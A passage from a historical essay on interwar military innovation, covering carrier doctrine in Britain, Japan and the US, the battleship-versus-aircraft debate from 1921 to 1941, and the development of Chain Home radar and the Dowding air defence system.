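The Royal Navy also had too little money to replace its early carriers. Their limitations determined which aircraft it could use, and those aircraft limited its tactics. Van Tol writes that it was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships." Having the first carriers was therefore partly a handicap. *Langley* was even more primitive, but the Americans treated it as an experiment and did not have to plan their fleet around it.

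British practice made the shortage of planes worse. The Royal Navy measured a carrier's capacity by its hangar, and it had neither Reeves's barrier nor the landing signal officers who guided American pilots onto the deck. Edwards calculates that by 1941 the US Navy had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of carrier, while the Royal Navy had one for every 1,430 tons. Per 20,000 tons of carrier, that is 37 American attack aircraft and 14 British. Edwards gives much of the credit to American aircraft and engine design, but the gap is so large that the different methods of storing and handling planes probably explain more of it.

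The newest British carriers also had armored flight decks, which added weight and left less room for aircraft. The British planned to shelter their planes in the hangar during an air attack, whereas the Americans planned to meet the attackers with fighters. British planners were thinking mainly of European and Mediterranean waters, where fighters might get little warning without radar, so armor was a sensible choice when the navy designed these ships.

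In 1941, American officers inspected the British armored carrier *Illustrious* in Virginia, where it was under repair after dive-bombers hit it with bombs heavy enough to pierce its armor. The officers were impressed, but the General Board answered their case for armored carriers by saying that the American design carried more than twice as many planes and was quicker to repair. Later in the war, British armored decks kept out Japanese suicide planes, which caused severe fires in the hangars of American carriers.

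The Royal Navy was ahead of the American and Japanese navies in using radar to direct fighters. In the Mediterranean, specially trained officers on its ships used radar reports to guide fighters toward incoming Italian planes. Britain invited American observers in the winter of 1940–41, and by the following summer Halsey was testing the method with *Yorktown*. The Americans had at first left the senior pilot in the air to direct the other fighters, but Halsey got better results when he gave the job to an officer on the ship, as the British did.

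### Japan

Japan went furthest in concentrating its carriers. According to Edwards, its navy learned from bombing China from 1937 onward to mass aircraft against one target and keep carriers together for mutual defense. In 1941, while American officers were still debating whether to operate carriers singly or together, Japan put its carriers under one command, the First Air Fleet. That December, six of them launched 183 planes against Pearl Harbor and had a second wave of 171 ready in less than ninety minutes.

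The First Air Fleet depended heavily on striking first. Its ships had no radar to direct their fighters, and Edwards thinks the Japanese navy counted on surprise and mobility to protect them. At Midway in June 1942, American code-breaking took away the surprise. American dive-bombers hit three of the four Japanese carriers there in quick succession, and Japan lost all four.

Japan was also short of trained replacements. It began the war with ten fleet carriers to the US Navy's seven, and with more experienced pilots, but Friedman finds that it planned for one great battle and never built up the reserves for a long campaign. The weakness was visible even before Midway. *Shōkaku*, one of Japan's two best carriers, missed that battle because bombs had damaged it in the Coral Sea a month earlier. Friedman lists its sister ship *Zuikaku* as damaged too, but *Zuikaku* was intact and stayed behind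 because its air group had lost so many planes and crews.

American planners had expected this kind of attrition. In 1931 the Bureau of Aeronautics estimated that the navy would need at least 14 carriers for a Pacific war, and that for the first nine months the entire American aircraft industry would only be able to replace losses. Before the war the US Navy set up programs to train pilots in large numbers. Training a small elite made more sense for Japan, which had little hope of matching American production and needed a short war. But Japan could not make the United States agree to a short war, so its planners were taking an enormous risk.

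### Prewar preparation or wartime learning

Jones argues that the mature American carrier force came mainly from learning during the war rather than from prewar planning. The battles around Guadalcanal in late 1942 are strong evidence for his argument. American carriers operated alone or in loosely connected pairs, without standard formations or reliable fighter direction. The navy lost *Wasp* and *Hornet*, and *Enterprise* suffered heavy damage. Osborne Hardison, who commanded *Enterprise* at the Battle of Santa Cruz that October, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

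The remedy took more than a year. King's staff did not issue its analyses of the autumn battles until March 1943, and that spring the navy still had no definitive guidance on how to organize several carriers together. New doctrine for the Pacific Fleet in mid-1943 let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining them. By early 1944 Task Force 58, the main American carrier force, had better radios and radar displays, and rooms on its ships where officers tracked every nearby aircraft. It could also send a steady flow of planes over a target, which reduced the problem of striking in pulses.

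Friedman and Edwards give more credit to the years before the war. Nimitz said afterward that the war games at the Naval War College in Newport had replicated nearly everything that happened in the Pacific. All but one of the admirals commanding combat formations in 1941 had attended the college, including some, such as Raymond Spruance, who had never trained as aviators but commanded carriers well. Edwards thinks the prewar concepts were basically sound, and blames the delay on too few ships, weak defenses against air attack and resistance from supporters of the battleship. After Midway, for example, King forbade multi-carrier formations until more escorts were available, a decision that reflected scarcity as much as a failure to understand carriers.

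Jones is right about the system of 1944. Nobody before the war had worked out how to coordinate fighters, strikes and escorts across many carriers. If officers had planned this in detail, they would not have needed to improvise it off Guadalcanal. The view that the games were decisive also does not easily explain where the ships came from. The United States planned 11 carriers in its program for 1941, most of them after the fall of France. Friedman finds that planners seem to have reached this total by scaling up an earlier plan rather than by studying a Pacific campaign. The earlier plan included four carriers in a 25 percent expansion of the navy, and Congress then approved 70 percent.

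But the American navy could learn from the battles of 1942 only because it had carriers and crews that survived them. The deck park, the large air groups, the repairable flight decks and the training programs all dated from before Pearl Harbor. Japan had the better multi-carrier organization in 1941 and could also have learned from combat, but it lost experienced aviators faster than it could train new ones. The American advantage in 1942 was mainly the ability to take heavy losses and keep fighting while officers worked out a doctrine.

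## Whether relying on battleships before 1941 was reasonable

The American, British and Japanese navies all built carriers between the wars, yet most of their senior officers still expected battleships to decide a war at sea. The evidence changed a great deal between 1921 and 1941, so this belief could have been sensible at the start of the period and a mistake by the end.

### The bombing tests of 1921

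In the summer of 1921, American army and navy planes bombed several former German warships off the Virginia coast, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*. Captain A. W. Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's air force, described the tests in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921). *Ostfriesland* lay at anchor about 70 miles offshore, with no crew to stop leaks and no guns firing back. The weather was good, and a line of destroyers guided the pilots to the target.

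On the first day the planes dropped 52 bombs of 250 to 600 pounds on *Ostfriesland* and scored 13 hits. The hits did little damage, but bombs that exploded in the water beside the hull opened leaks, and by morning the stern had sunk three feet. The planes then dropped five 1,000-pound bombs, and three hit without doing vital damage. Army bombers under General Billy Mitchell, who campaigned for air power, then dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. All seven missed, but one exploded close under the stern, and the ship rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the first 2,000-pound bomb fell.

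Both sides of the dispute over the 1921 bombing tests had a fair case. Aviation Week (1921) reported that the army had sunk a 23,000-ton battleship "in Fourteen Minutes", but left out the previous day's bombing. The Joint Army and Navy Board concluded that the tests did "not prove that the battleship is obsolete", as reprinted in JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021). The board objected that the target ships could not maneuver, shoot or repair damage. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021), Mitchell answered that the rules had restricted his bombs and hits, and that a battleship full of ammunition would have suffered further explosions.

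A less famous test that summer was more relevant to war at sea. Thirteen seaplanes had to find and attack the old American battleship *Iowa*, which was moving under remote control, with concrete practice bombs. By Johnson's count, they scored two hits with 80 bombs, or 2.5 percent. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, adds that *Iowa* was making only six knots and that most bombs fell near the bow because the pilots had overestimated its speed. Johnson replied to critics that near misses could also sink a ship, and that a target the size of *Ostfriesland* would have been hit 15 times. Even that would have been a 19 percent hit rate against a very slow ship that was not shooting back.

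Pilots had to bomb from high up to pierce armor, but the higher they flew, the less often they hit. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 4,000 feet, the height used against *Iowa*, this is about 500 feet per second. Johnson put the top speed of a well-shaped 1,000-pound bomb at about 1,100 feet per second, but it would have to fall 30,000 or 40,000 feet to reach it. Energy increases with the square of speed, so a bomb dropped from 4,000 feet would strike with about a fifth of the energy it would have at top speed.

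Johnson noted that the Navy had no carriers and that only the lightest planes could land on one. He concluded that aircraft would not seriously threaten ships more than 200 miles from shore until heavy bombers could operate from carriers. He also warned that a navy without a well-trained air force would be in serious danger against a navy that had one. This is close to what a calibrated planner should have believed in 1921. It justified keeping the battleships and buying a carrier, and reconsidering the reliance on battleships once heavy bombers could operate from carriers.

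### The case against aircraft in the 1920s

The fullest skeptical argument appeared in May 1925 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. Its author argued that land-based planes could not reach most of the ocean, and that the Washington treaty kept Japan's carrier force small. Weather could also ground planes, as it had those of the British Dover Patrol on 14 days in December 1915. A bomber carried only one bomb big enough to hurt a battleship, so its crew could not correct their aim after a miss, whereas gunners expected to miss with their first salvo and then adjust.

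Most of this was true at the time. Van Tol agrees that the bombs of the 1920s could not destroy a battleship and that carrier planes could not have lifted bombs heavy enough to do so. Torpedoes were powerful enough, but to drop one, a pilot had to fly low and straight toward the ship's guns, which was nearly suicidal.

The skeptic wrongly treated temporary limits as permanent. He wrote that no development in aviation, "past or future", could change the fighter's advantage over the bomber. He also assumed that a fleet's fighters would find the bombers in time. Before ships had radar, a lookout who spotted bombers 15 miles away, flying at 180 miles an hour, would have had about five minutes' warning. This short warning left battleships exposed, but carriers even more so, because carriers were full of fuel and bombs and had much less armor.

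By 1930 *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had shown that carriers could launch large strikes, but not that their planes could sink a battleship at sea. Treaties banned new battleships until the end of 1936, so the US Navy had to decide whether to modernize its old ones and whether to build the carriers it was still allowed. Between 1922 and 1932 it started or received money for only one new carrier, which *Navy Force Planning and Design, 1933–2019* (Curzon, Perinovic and colleagues, 2025) attributes mainly to presidents and Congresses that wanted to save money. The General Board studied cruisers with small flight decks as a substitute. A planner in 1930 had good reason to want more carriers, but little reason to scrap battleships the Navy already owned.

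### The British inquiry of 1936

As the ban on new battleships neared its end, the British government asked four ministers, led by Sir Thomas Inskip, whether aircraft had made such ships obsolete. According to the Evening Post's *The Capital Ship* (1936), the ministers accepted that a large air force could destroy or cripple even the most heavily armored ship in favorable conditions. They still recommended building battleships, because Britain would "have lost the Empire" if it stopped building and the air enthusiasts were wrong, whereas it would have wasted money if it kept building and they were right.

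This is the bet described earlier in terms of *p*, *N* and *W*, where *p* is now the chance that battleships were still essential. If losing the empire would have been 50 times as bad as wasting the money, Britain should have built battleships whenever *p* was greater than 1/51, or about 2 percent. On that assumption, even a minister who was 90 percent sure that battleships were obsolete should have voted for new ones.

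But the same reasoning applies to aircraft, since neglecting them could also have lost the empire. The Spectator's *Bomb and Battleship* (1936) made nearly this point, suggesting that the safe answer was to build battleships and also as many planes as if there were no battleships. It added that spending had to stop somewhere. The ministers avoided this problem by ruling the relative cost of ships and planes irrelevant. They still cited an expert estimate that one battleship cost as much as 43 medium bombers, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 planes that enthusiasts claimed.

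The ministers were more open about what they did not know. The Admiralty and the Air Ministry disagreed about how badly antiaircraft fire would spoil a bomber's aim. The ministers called this their hardest problem and asked for more realistic trials. In 1938 Inskip told Parliament that experiments were continuing (Hansard 1938). By contrast, the naval journalist Hector Bywater had already predicted that Britain's next battleships would be "virtually bomb-proof" (The Press, *Aircraft Not Danger to Battleships*, 1936).

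### What the Naval War College taught in 1937

The Naval War College's *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* (1937), a pamphlet for students, is a good record of official American opinion a year later. By then a carrier bomber could carry a 1,000-pound bomb or a torpedo. The college expected a 1,000-pound bomb to blow a hole through three decks of a heavy ship, and a 500-pound bomb exploding underwater within two or three feet of the hull to do about as much damage as a torpedo. In good weather, land-based planes could bomb ships 500 miles away. Carrier planes could now lift a bomb heavy enough to do serious damage, which partly met the condition Johnson had set in 1921.

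The college still saw severe limits on air attack. It calculated that it would take 1,200 planes to carry as many large bombs in one flight as a battleship carried heavy shells. This comparison understated what planes could do, since they could return for more bombs and strike far beyond the range of guns. Torpedo planes needed smoke to hide them from gunfire. At night, flares could light up a ship but were of little use for finding one, and the college admitted that nobody had explored night attacks very well. It told students that "very frankly, no one knows the answer" to how much damage a squadron or two could do to a battleship. The hit rates in its exercise rules were a rough average of officers' estimates.

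The pamphlet made stronger claims about the effect of aircraft on a whole campaign. It told students that even great superiority in other ships might not make up for a lack of aircraft. Its example was the crisis over Ethiopia, when Britain moved its much stronger fleet to the two ends of the Mediterranean, largely because of Italian air power in the college's view. It also warned commanders that they might lose most of their carriers before the main battle began.

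### American building plans, 1938–40

If that warning was right, the Navy needed plenty of carriers. But the building program that followed the Naval Act of May 1938 called for 14 new battleships and five carriers by 1948. The table uses figures from Curzon and colleagues. Some rows count new ships and others count a whole fleet, so the proportions are only roughly comparable.

| Plan or law | What it counts | Battleships | Carriers |
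|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year program, 1938 | New ships | 14 | 5 |
| General Board estimate, December 1938 | Whole fleet for two oceans | 40 | 18 |
| General Board estimate, 1940 | Whole fleet to attack in one ocean and defend in the other | 32 | 15 |
| Naval expansion act, June 1940 | New ships | 0 | 3 |
| Two-Ocean Navy Act, July 1940 | New ships | 7 | 7 |

Part of the imbalance in 1938 came from the treaties. The United States had started no battleships between 1921 and 1937, so many of the 14 would replace old ships. But the December 1938 estimate shows that officers still measured a fleet by its battleships. The General Board first calculated that it needed 40 battleships to match Germany, Italy and Japan while some of the 40 were away for repairs. It then added a "balanced" supporting fleet that included 18 carriers.

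The two laws of 1940 together provided for ten carriers and seven battleships, a large shift in only two years. Congress passed the first law on June 14, and the House approved the second on June 22. Carrier planes had not yet disabled any modern battleship, so the shift was not a response to the war at sea. The collapse of France had made Congress willing to pay for far more ships of nearly every type.

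### The ship losses of 1940 and 1941

On June 8, 1940, shortly before the first of those laws passed, the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* caught the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway and sank it with gunfire. Naval Gazing's *The Battleship and the Carrier* (2020) notes that *Glorious* had only two destroyers with it and was flying no patrols. Poor precautions therefore contributed to the loss, but so did the weakness of carriers at close range, and a planner could reasonably conclude that carriers needed heavy ships nearby.

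The evidence then began to favor aircraft. In November 1940, torpedo planes from the British carrier *Illustrious* disabled three Italian battleships in the harbor at Taranto. This showed that anchored battleships were in danger even in a defended port, as the British ministers had feared in 1936. In May 1941, British aircraft found the German battleship *Bismarck* in the Atlantic, and a torpedo from a carrier plane wrecked its steering. The British battleships *Rodney* and *King George V* then caught up and destroyed its guns. The hit was lucky, but it fit the 1937 pamphlet's prediction that aircraft would be especially useful for slowing an enemy until surface ships arrived.

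In an article written before Pearl Harbor and published by the U.S. Naval Institute in December 1941, an informed observer of these events wanted more carriers in place of a planned class of large cruisers. He also wanted future battleships to make only about 21 knots and carry more armor and guns, since no ship could outrun a plane. The battleship proposal followed logically from the *Bismarck* chase, but such ships could not have kept up with carriers, and escorting carriers became one of the main jobs of the fast battleships the Navy was already building.

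Before December 1941, aircraft alone had never sunk a battleship under way at sea. On December 10, three days after Pearl Harbor, land-based Japanese planes sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Naval Gazing counts 85 planes, which hit with eight of the 49 torpedoes they launched, or 16 percent. *Repulse* dated from the First World War, *Prince of Wales* had serious design flaws, and neither had fighter cover, so a stronger force might have survived. But the ships had been moving and shooting back, which removed the main objection to the tests of 1921. The Japanese used about 43 planes for each ship, which happens to be the number of bombers the British ministers thought they could buy for the price of one battleship. Nearly all the planes returned and could attack again.

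### Sentiment or insurance

In 1965, Basil Liddell Hart, the tank advocate, compared admirals' attachment to their battleships with a bishop's attachment to his cathedral. He thought no technical evidence could shake the admirals' devotion.

Van Tol explains their choices more simply. Navies could not afford enough carriers to prove that the battleship was obsolete, and the evidence was too weak to risk building no battleships, so the United States and Japan bought both. In the early 1920s the US Navy's General Board called it "the height of unwisdom" to rely on theories about untried weapons. An officer could use that argument to resist any change, but the Navy kept testing such theories, which is hard to explain if its admirals cared only about tradition.

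Later fighting also suggests that battleships were still useful. Naval Gazing finds that aircraft sank five battleships or battlecruisers at sea during the war, while ships and submarines sank nine. The Japanese *Musashi* took 19 torpedoes and 17 bombs before sinking in 1944. Carriers of the period could rarely fight at night or in storms, but in December 1943 the British battleship *Duke of York* led the force that sank *Scharnhorst* in the dark during an Arctic gale.

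James FitzSimonds goes further and argues that battleships remained central to naval power in the Pacific even in 1944 and 1945. *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (The Diplomat, 2020), a review of his article, objects that carriers could find and damage a battleship from far away and leave other ships or submarines to sink it, while battleships had almost no way to reach a carrier. The review's judgment seems better. Rountree's *The Final Countdown* (2023) attributes the American fleet's success to using the two types together. This supports having bought both, but it does not show how many of each to buy.

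### When caution became a mistake

On the evidence of the time, it was reasonable to keep battleships throughout the period and to build some new ones after 1936. Japan, Germany and Italy all had them, and no navy could count on the good weather and daylight that aircraft needed. The American mistake was the small number of carriers in the 1938 program. Officers could have recognized this at the time, without the lesson of Midway, because the Navy's own college had taught a year earlier that a fleet without aircraft might be fatally weak and that the Navy might lose most of its carriers early. If officers believed either statement, five new carriers in ten years were too few.

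The Navy had some excuses. Aircraft were improving so fast that in 1937 the General Board opposed buying large numbers of carrier planes that would soon be obsolete, and van Tol treats this as a real drawback of change. But rapid obsolescence was a better reason to delay buying planes than to delay building carriers, since a carrier could take on newer planes throughout its life. Congress also limited total tonnage, but the limit did not require building nearly three new battleships for every new carrier.

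Congress had largely corrected the proportion of battleships to carriers by July 1940, but the Navy's General Board was slower to change. In January 1942, after Pearl Harbor and the attack off Malaya, the board proposed a fleet of 34 battleships and 24 carriers and still gave battleships priority over large carriers. By then this was clearly a misjudgment. Admiral Ernest King, who now commanded the Navy, overruled the board in May, a month before Midway. He indefinitely postponed seven battleships so that their steel could go to five carriers and ten cruisers.

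## Chain Home and the British air defence system

British air defense officers in 1934 had a method for directing fighters but no way to detect bombers early enough. This was nearly the opposite of the problem with tanks and carriers, where officers had the machine but disagreed about how to use it. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) cites a government estimate from November 1934 that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning to intercept aircraft approaching at 250 miles an hour. A bomber at that speed covers about 67 miles in sixteen minutes, but a person listening on the coast could hear one from only five or six miles away.

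The army hoped to extend that distance with concrete mirrors that focused engine noise onto microphones. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* describes one on Romney Marsh that was 200 feet long. In 1932 a mirror of this size picked up aircraft 30 miles away. But sound takes almost two and a half minutes to travel 30 miles, and a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour would be ten miles closer by then, leaving less than five minutes' warning. The mirrors also picked up other noises. According to Purbeck Radar, a passing milk cart ruined a demonstration that Hugh Dowding, the RAF's head of research, had come to watch.

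### The fear of the bomber

In June 1917, a daylight raid by German bombers killed 162 people in London, and many people expected the next war to begin with far worse raids. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through." He was arguing for limits on bombing, but the public took him to mean that Britain could not defend itself against bombers.

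Alexander, in *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, calls Baldwin disingenuous because defenders had done well in the RAF's own exercises. They intercepted half the raids in 1927 and all but nine of 57 daylight raids in 1928. In 1931, fighters intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids on London and 46 percent of night raids. But a raid could be intercepted without being stopped. Cortes reports that by 1934 fighters could intercept only two of every five attacking planes.

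Faster bombers probably explain part of this decline. Under the RAF's plan of the 1920s, fighters waited on the ground and then climbed to meet the enemy in a zone that began 35 miles inland. A bomber flying at 100 miles an hour took 21 minutes to cover that distance, but at 250 miles an hour it would take just over eight. Fighters also climbed faster than before. The Hawker Fury of 1931 could reach 20,000 feet in under eight minutes, while the Sopwith Snipe of 1918 needed more than ten to reach half that height. But observers still had to report the raid and pilots still had to take off, so almost no time was left. Baldwin exaggerated the danger from the bombers of 1932 but was nearly right about the next generation of bombers.

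### From a death ray to the Daventry test

Albert Rowe, an Air Ministry official, read through the ministry's files on air defense and warned his superior, Harry Wimperis, that Britain would lose a major war unless somebody discovered something new. Wimperis proposed a committee of scientists, which first met in January 1935. Its chairman was Henry Tizard, a chemist who had served in the army's air arm in the First World War. Rowe and Wimperis joined him, along with the physiologist A. V. Hill, who had worked on antiaircraft gunnery, and the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former naval officer. The RAF had previously limited civilian experts to equipment design, but the Tizard Committee could also make recommendations about tactics and operations.

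Inventors had claimed for years that a radio "death ray" could disable pilots or engines. Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough, whether this was possible. According to the reconstruction in *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999), Watson-Watt replied that raising a pilot's temperature by 2°C would take a transmitter of about five gigawatts, half a million times the power of the BBC's shortwave transmitter at Daventry.

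Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead. He remembered a 1932 report by Post Office engineers that passing planes disturbed their signals. A bomber's metal wings, about 25 meters across, would act as an antenna for waves 50 meters long. Wilkins calculated that each ampere of current in the transmitting antenna would produce a field of about 14 millivolts per meter at a bomber 8.5 kilometers away. This field would drive about 1.5 milliamperes through the wings, which would send a wave back to the ground with a strength of 15 to 20 microvolts per meter. Broadcasting transmitters of the time used about 15 amperes. Even after a generous allowance for losses, the echo would measure about 100 microvolts per meter, which ordinary receivers could pick up. Watson-Watt worried that the answer might be wrong by a factor of ten, but thought that "even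 that would not be fatal."

Dowding wanted a demonstration before he released £10,000 for research. On February 26, 1935, Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe set up a receiver in a field near Weedon, in Northamptonshire, while a Heyford bomber flew through the beam of the Daventry transmitter. Cortes dates the test to February 1934, evidently a misprint, since the committee did not yet exist. IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) records that the bomber was too far east on its first run and nothing appeared on the screen, although Austin writes that everything went exactly to plan. The bomber showed up on later passes, and Science Museum Group's *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson-Watt in 1935* puts the distance at eight miles.

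A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers eight miles in under two minutes, and the test equipment could not measure an aircraft's distance. The test justified paying for research, but it would not have justified building a chain of stations.

### How radar measures range

The Daventry transmitter sent out a continuous wave, so Watson-Watt's team had to switch to pulses before it could measure distance. If an echo returns after time *t*, the range is

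*R* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 186,000 miles per second. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. An echo from 80 miles away returns in slightly less than a thousandth of a second. No clock on the wall could time this, but a cathode-ray tube could. A spot of light began to cross the screen as each pulse left, and an echo pushed the spot out of line, so the operator could read the range from the position of the kink. Comparing the signals in differently placed antennas gave the aircraft's direction and height.

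Longer range required far more power. The pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches the aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. Together these effects give

received power ∝ transmitted power / *R*⁴

Doubling a radar's range takes 16 times (2⁴) the power if nothing else changes. In July 1935 the team, by then working at Orfordness on the Suffolk coast, detected planes 40 miles away. Extending this to 67 miles would take nearly eight times the power, or equivalent improvements in the antennas and receiver.

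### Paying in stages

The government committed more money as the results improved. The amounts below come from Cortes. *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* (Lynch, 2019) gives the same figures for the five stations and the complete chain.

| Date | Results so far | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| February 1935 | Signs of an aircraft about 8 miles away | £10,000 of research |
| December 1935 | Detection at 40 miles or more, with rough heights | Five stations covering the approaches to London, for £60,000 |
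| By September 1939 | Working stations and successful exercises | Chain Home, a coastal line of 20 stations, for about £10 million in all |

The first payment was a thousandth of the eventual cost, so the government could have abandoned radar in 1935 and lost very little. It took some risks to save time. Lynch notes that the government authorized a coastal system in September 1935, the same month the team demonstrated the pulse method the stations would use. But it was then risking only thousands of pounds. Even the complete chain cost only about 2.5 percent of what Britain spent on defense in 1938.

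Watson-Watt called his design rule "the cult of the imperfect." His team used ready-made parts where it could, and preferred an adequate station soon to a better one too late. The first stations could not detect low-flying aircraft, and reading their screens took a lot of skill. Lynch thinks the chain would probably not have been ready for the war if the engineers had waited to solve these problems. The rule worked partly because the engineers knew about the faults and could correct them separately. For example, they later added smaller stations, called Chain Home Low, to detect low-flying aircraft.

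The committee also had to turn ideas down. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, joined it with Churchill's help and demanded more money for infrared detection and aerial mines. The other members concluded that infrared would take too long to develop and that pilots could see and avoid the mines. By the summer of 1936 the quarrel was so bitter that several members resigned, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann. This decision was reasonable because the radar team had shown better results every few months and Lindemann's alternatives were still far from working, though removing a critic is often a bad sign.

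### The Biggin Hill trials

Early warning would achieve little unless controllers could guide fighters to a moving target. In 1936, before the first working station was finished, the committee persuaded the RAF to practice this at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London. Controllers assumed they had about fifteen minutes' warning and used radio to direct fighters toward planes acting as bombers.

Calculating each interception course proved too slow, so Tizard suggested a shortcut that became known as the "Tizzy Angle." The controller imagined a line between the bombers and the fighters. If the bombers' course made a 40-degree angle with that line, he sent the fighters off at 40 degrees from the other end. The two courses then formed equal sides of a triangle, so fighters flying at the bombers' speed would reach its tip at the same time as the bombers, and faster fighters would arrive first.

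By the end of 1936, the trials suggested that the RAF could intercept 90 percent of daylight raids if the bombers stayed at a constant height, and about 60 percent if they changed height. Like the American naval war games at Newport, the trials let officers practice with equipment they did not yet have. The trials also made interception look easier than it was, because the controllers had cleaner information than real radar would supply. In a 1937 exercise with an actual radar station, Dowding heard the bombers pass overhead while the controllers were still trying to find them. The controllers had received too many reports, some contradictory.

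### One raid through the Dowding system

Dowding took charge of the RAF's new Fighter Command in July 1936. The network he built, now called the Dowding system, combined radar with observers, telephones, plotting rooms and controllers. The historian Derek Wood follows a typical 1940 raid through the system in a talk printed in Probert and Cox's *The Battle Re-Thought* (1991).

A Chain Home station first detects the German planes as they gather over France. Its operators telephone the planes' range, position and height to the filter room at Fighter Command headquarters, Bentley Priory, outside London. Neighboring stations may place the same raid in different spots, so the filter room staff combine the reports into one track, discard false ones and give the raid a number. They also have to work out whether the planes are British.

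The filter room sends the track to the operations room next door and to the commanders of the regions (Groups) and subdivisions (Sectors) concerned. In each place, plotters mark the track with counters on a table that has the same grid. They change the color of the counters every five minutes and remove each counter after fifteen. A bomber can fly 21 miles in five minutes, so fighters sent to an old position could end up in the wrong place.

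The radar faces out to sea, so it cannot follow the raid inland. Once the planes cross the coast, the Observer Corps, a network of about 30,000 people, tracks them by eye and ear.

The Group commander decides which Sector should respond and how many fighters to send. The Sector controller then orders squadrons into the air. So he can track them, selected fighters automatically transmit a radio signal for 15 seconds of every minute. Two or three ground stations take bearings on the signal, and the lines cross at the fighter's position. The controller radios courses and heights to the squadron until its leader sees the enemy and takes over.

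German listeners could understand some of these orders. In his official report, *The Battle of Britain*, Dowding (1946) describes how he used this. "Angels" was the code word for height in thousands of feet, but he arranged for "Angels 18" to mean 21,000 feet. More than once, German fighters arriving to dive on a British patrol were themselves attacked from above.

Dowding kept identification at his headquarters and left tactical decisions to the Groups and Sectors, because he thought no central commander could keep up with heavy fighting.

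### The record in 1940

During the Battle of Britain, from July to October 1940, Germany lost almost 2,000 planes and the RAF about 1,500, by Cortes's count. Germany failed to win control of the air, which it needed for an invasion. Chain Home's average range was about 80 miles, according to Dowding, which gave 19 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour. This slightly exceeded the 1934 requirement. With this warning, fighters could wait on the ground instead of wearing out pilots and engines on constant patrols. The German fighter ace Adolf Galland later called the system "a very bitter surprise."

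The chain also survived attack better than might be expected, given its tall, exposed towers. Wood explains that the wires strung between the towers made it harder for pilots to aim. After bombs badly damaged the station at Poling, in Sussex, a mobile set was working in nearby woods within about a day and a half.

The system performed much worse in other respects. The main stations detected nothing below 1,000 feet, and Chain Home Low had a range of only about 30 miles and could not measure height accurately. Estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent. Dowding considered telling British planes from German ones the filter room's hardest and most important task. On September 6, 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes during a false alarm, killing one of the pilots. A device that gave British planes a distinctive radar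 echo became generally available only during 1940.

The system was also incomplete. In February 1940 Dowding asked for more airfields and better warning in the south and west of England. The Air Ministry did not approve this until May, and the work was far from finished when Germany began using airfields in France.

The system's greatest failure was at night. A controller could bring a pilot within a few miles of the enemy, which was close enough in daylight but usually not in darkness or cloud. A later Fighter Command report in The London Gazette concluded that only a new kind of ground radar, working with radar sets in the fighters, could solve the problem. Meanwhile, German bombing of British cities killed more than 23,000 people. Baldwin's remark about the bomber was still largely true at night eight years after he made it.

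Historians disagree about how close Britain came to losing the daylight battle. According to Alexander's summary of his work, John Ferris considers it a walkover for the defenders. Dowding wrote in 1941 that the situation had been "critical in the extreme" and that most of his squadrons had become little more than training units. He had poor information about German strength but knew the condition of his own squadrons, so his account is a good reason to doubt that the battle was a walkover.

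### Who deserves the credit

Posen mainly credits civilians, who he says imposed air defense on an RAF devoted to bombing. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* takes a similar view, emphasizing a 1937 spending review by Thomas Inskip, the minister for defense coordination, who wanted to prepare for a long war rather than match Germany bomber for bomber. In 1938 the government increased fighter production and cut bomber production, partly because fighters were cheaper. Many RAF officers disliked the change, so this was a real civilian intervention. But Inskip's review came more than two years after the Daventry test and a year after the creation of Fighter Command. It helps explain how many fighters Dowding had in 1940, but not where radar or the control system came from.

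Rosen thinks air defense developed gradually inside the RAF from 1923, with its leaders' support, but the tradition was older. In 1917 Major General Edward Ashmore took command of both London's guns and its fighters, and linked ground observers to an operations center by telephone. Wood notes that Ashmore already used gridded maps, standard counters and fixed reporting procedures. In 1923 Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's chief and a firm believer in bombing, proposed only 13 fighter squadrons in a home force of 52. His senior officers persuaded him to accept 17. Jordan, in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, argues that Trenchard's colleagues could outvote him, and cites Ferris's judgment that British air defense was "the best on earth" by 1934.

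Alexander and Jordan both published in the journal of the RAF, which has an obvious interest in its own reputation, but they rely on meeting records and exercise results from before the outcome was known. Their evidence makes it hard to believe that the RAF neglected air defense until civilians stepped in. However, the best air defense in the world still intercepted only two in five planes in 1934.

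Cortes gives the main credit to scientists who worked directly on military operations. Their role had indeed been neglected. *How Britain was saved by radar*, a review in Physics World, describes a visit to the museum at an RAF operations room from the battle, which had pictures of senior officers but none of Tizard or Watson-Watt. But Cortes goes too far when he argues that the concepts behind the Dowding system originated with the Tizard Committee. Ashmore had already combined scattered reports into one picture and used it to direct the defenses. The scientists added radar, which nobody in the RAF had been looking for, and ran the careful trials that worked out how to use its readings to intercept aircraft.

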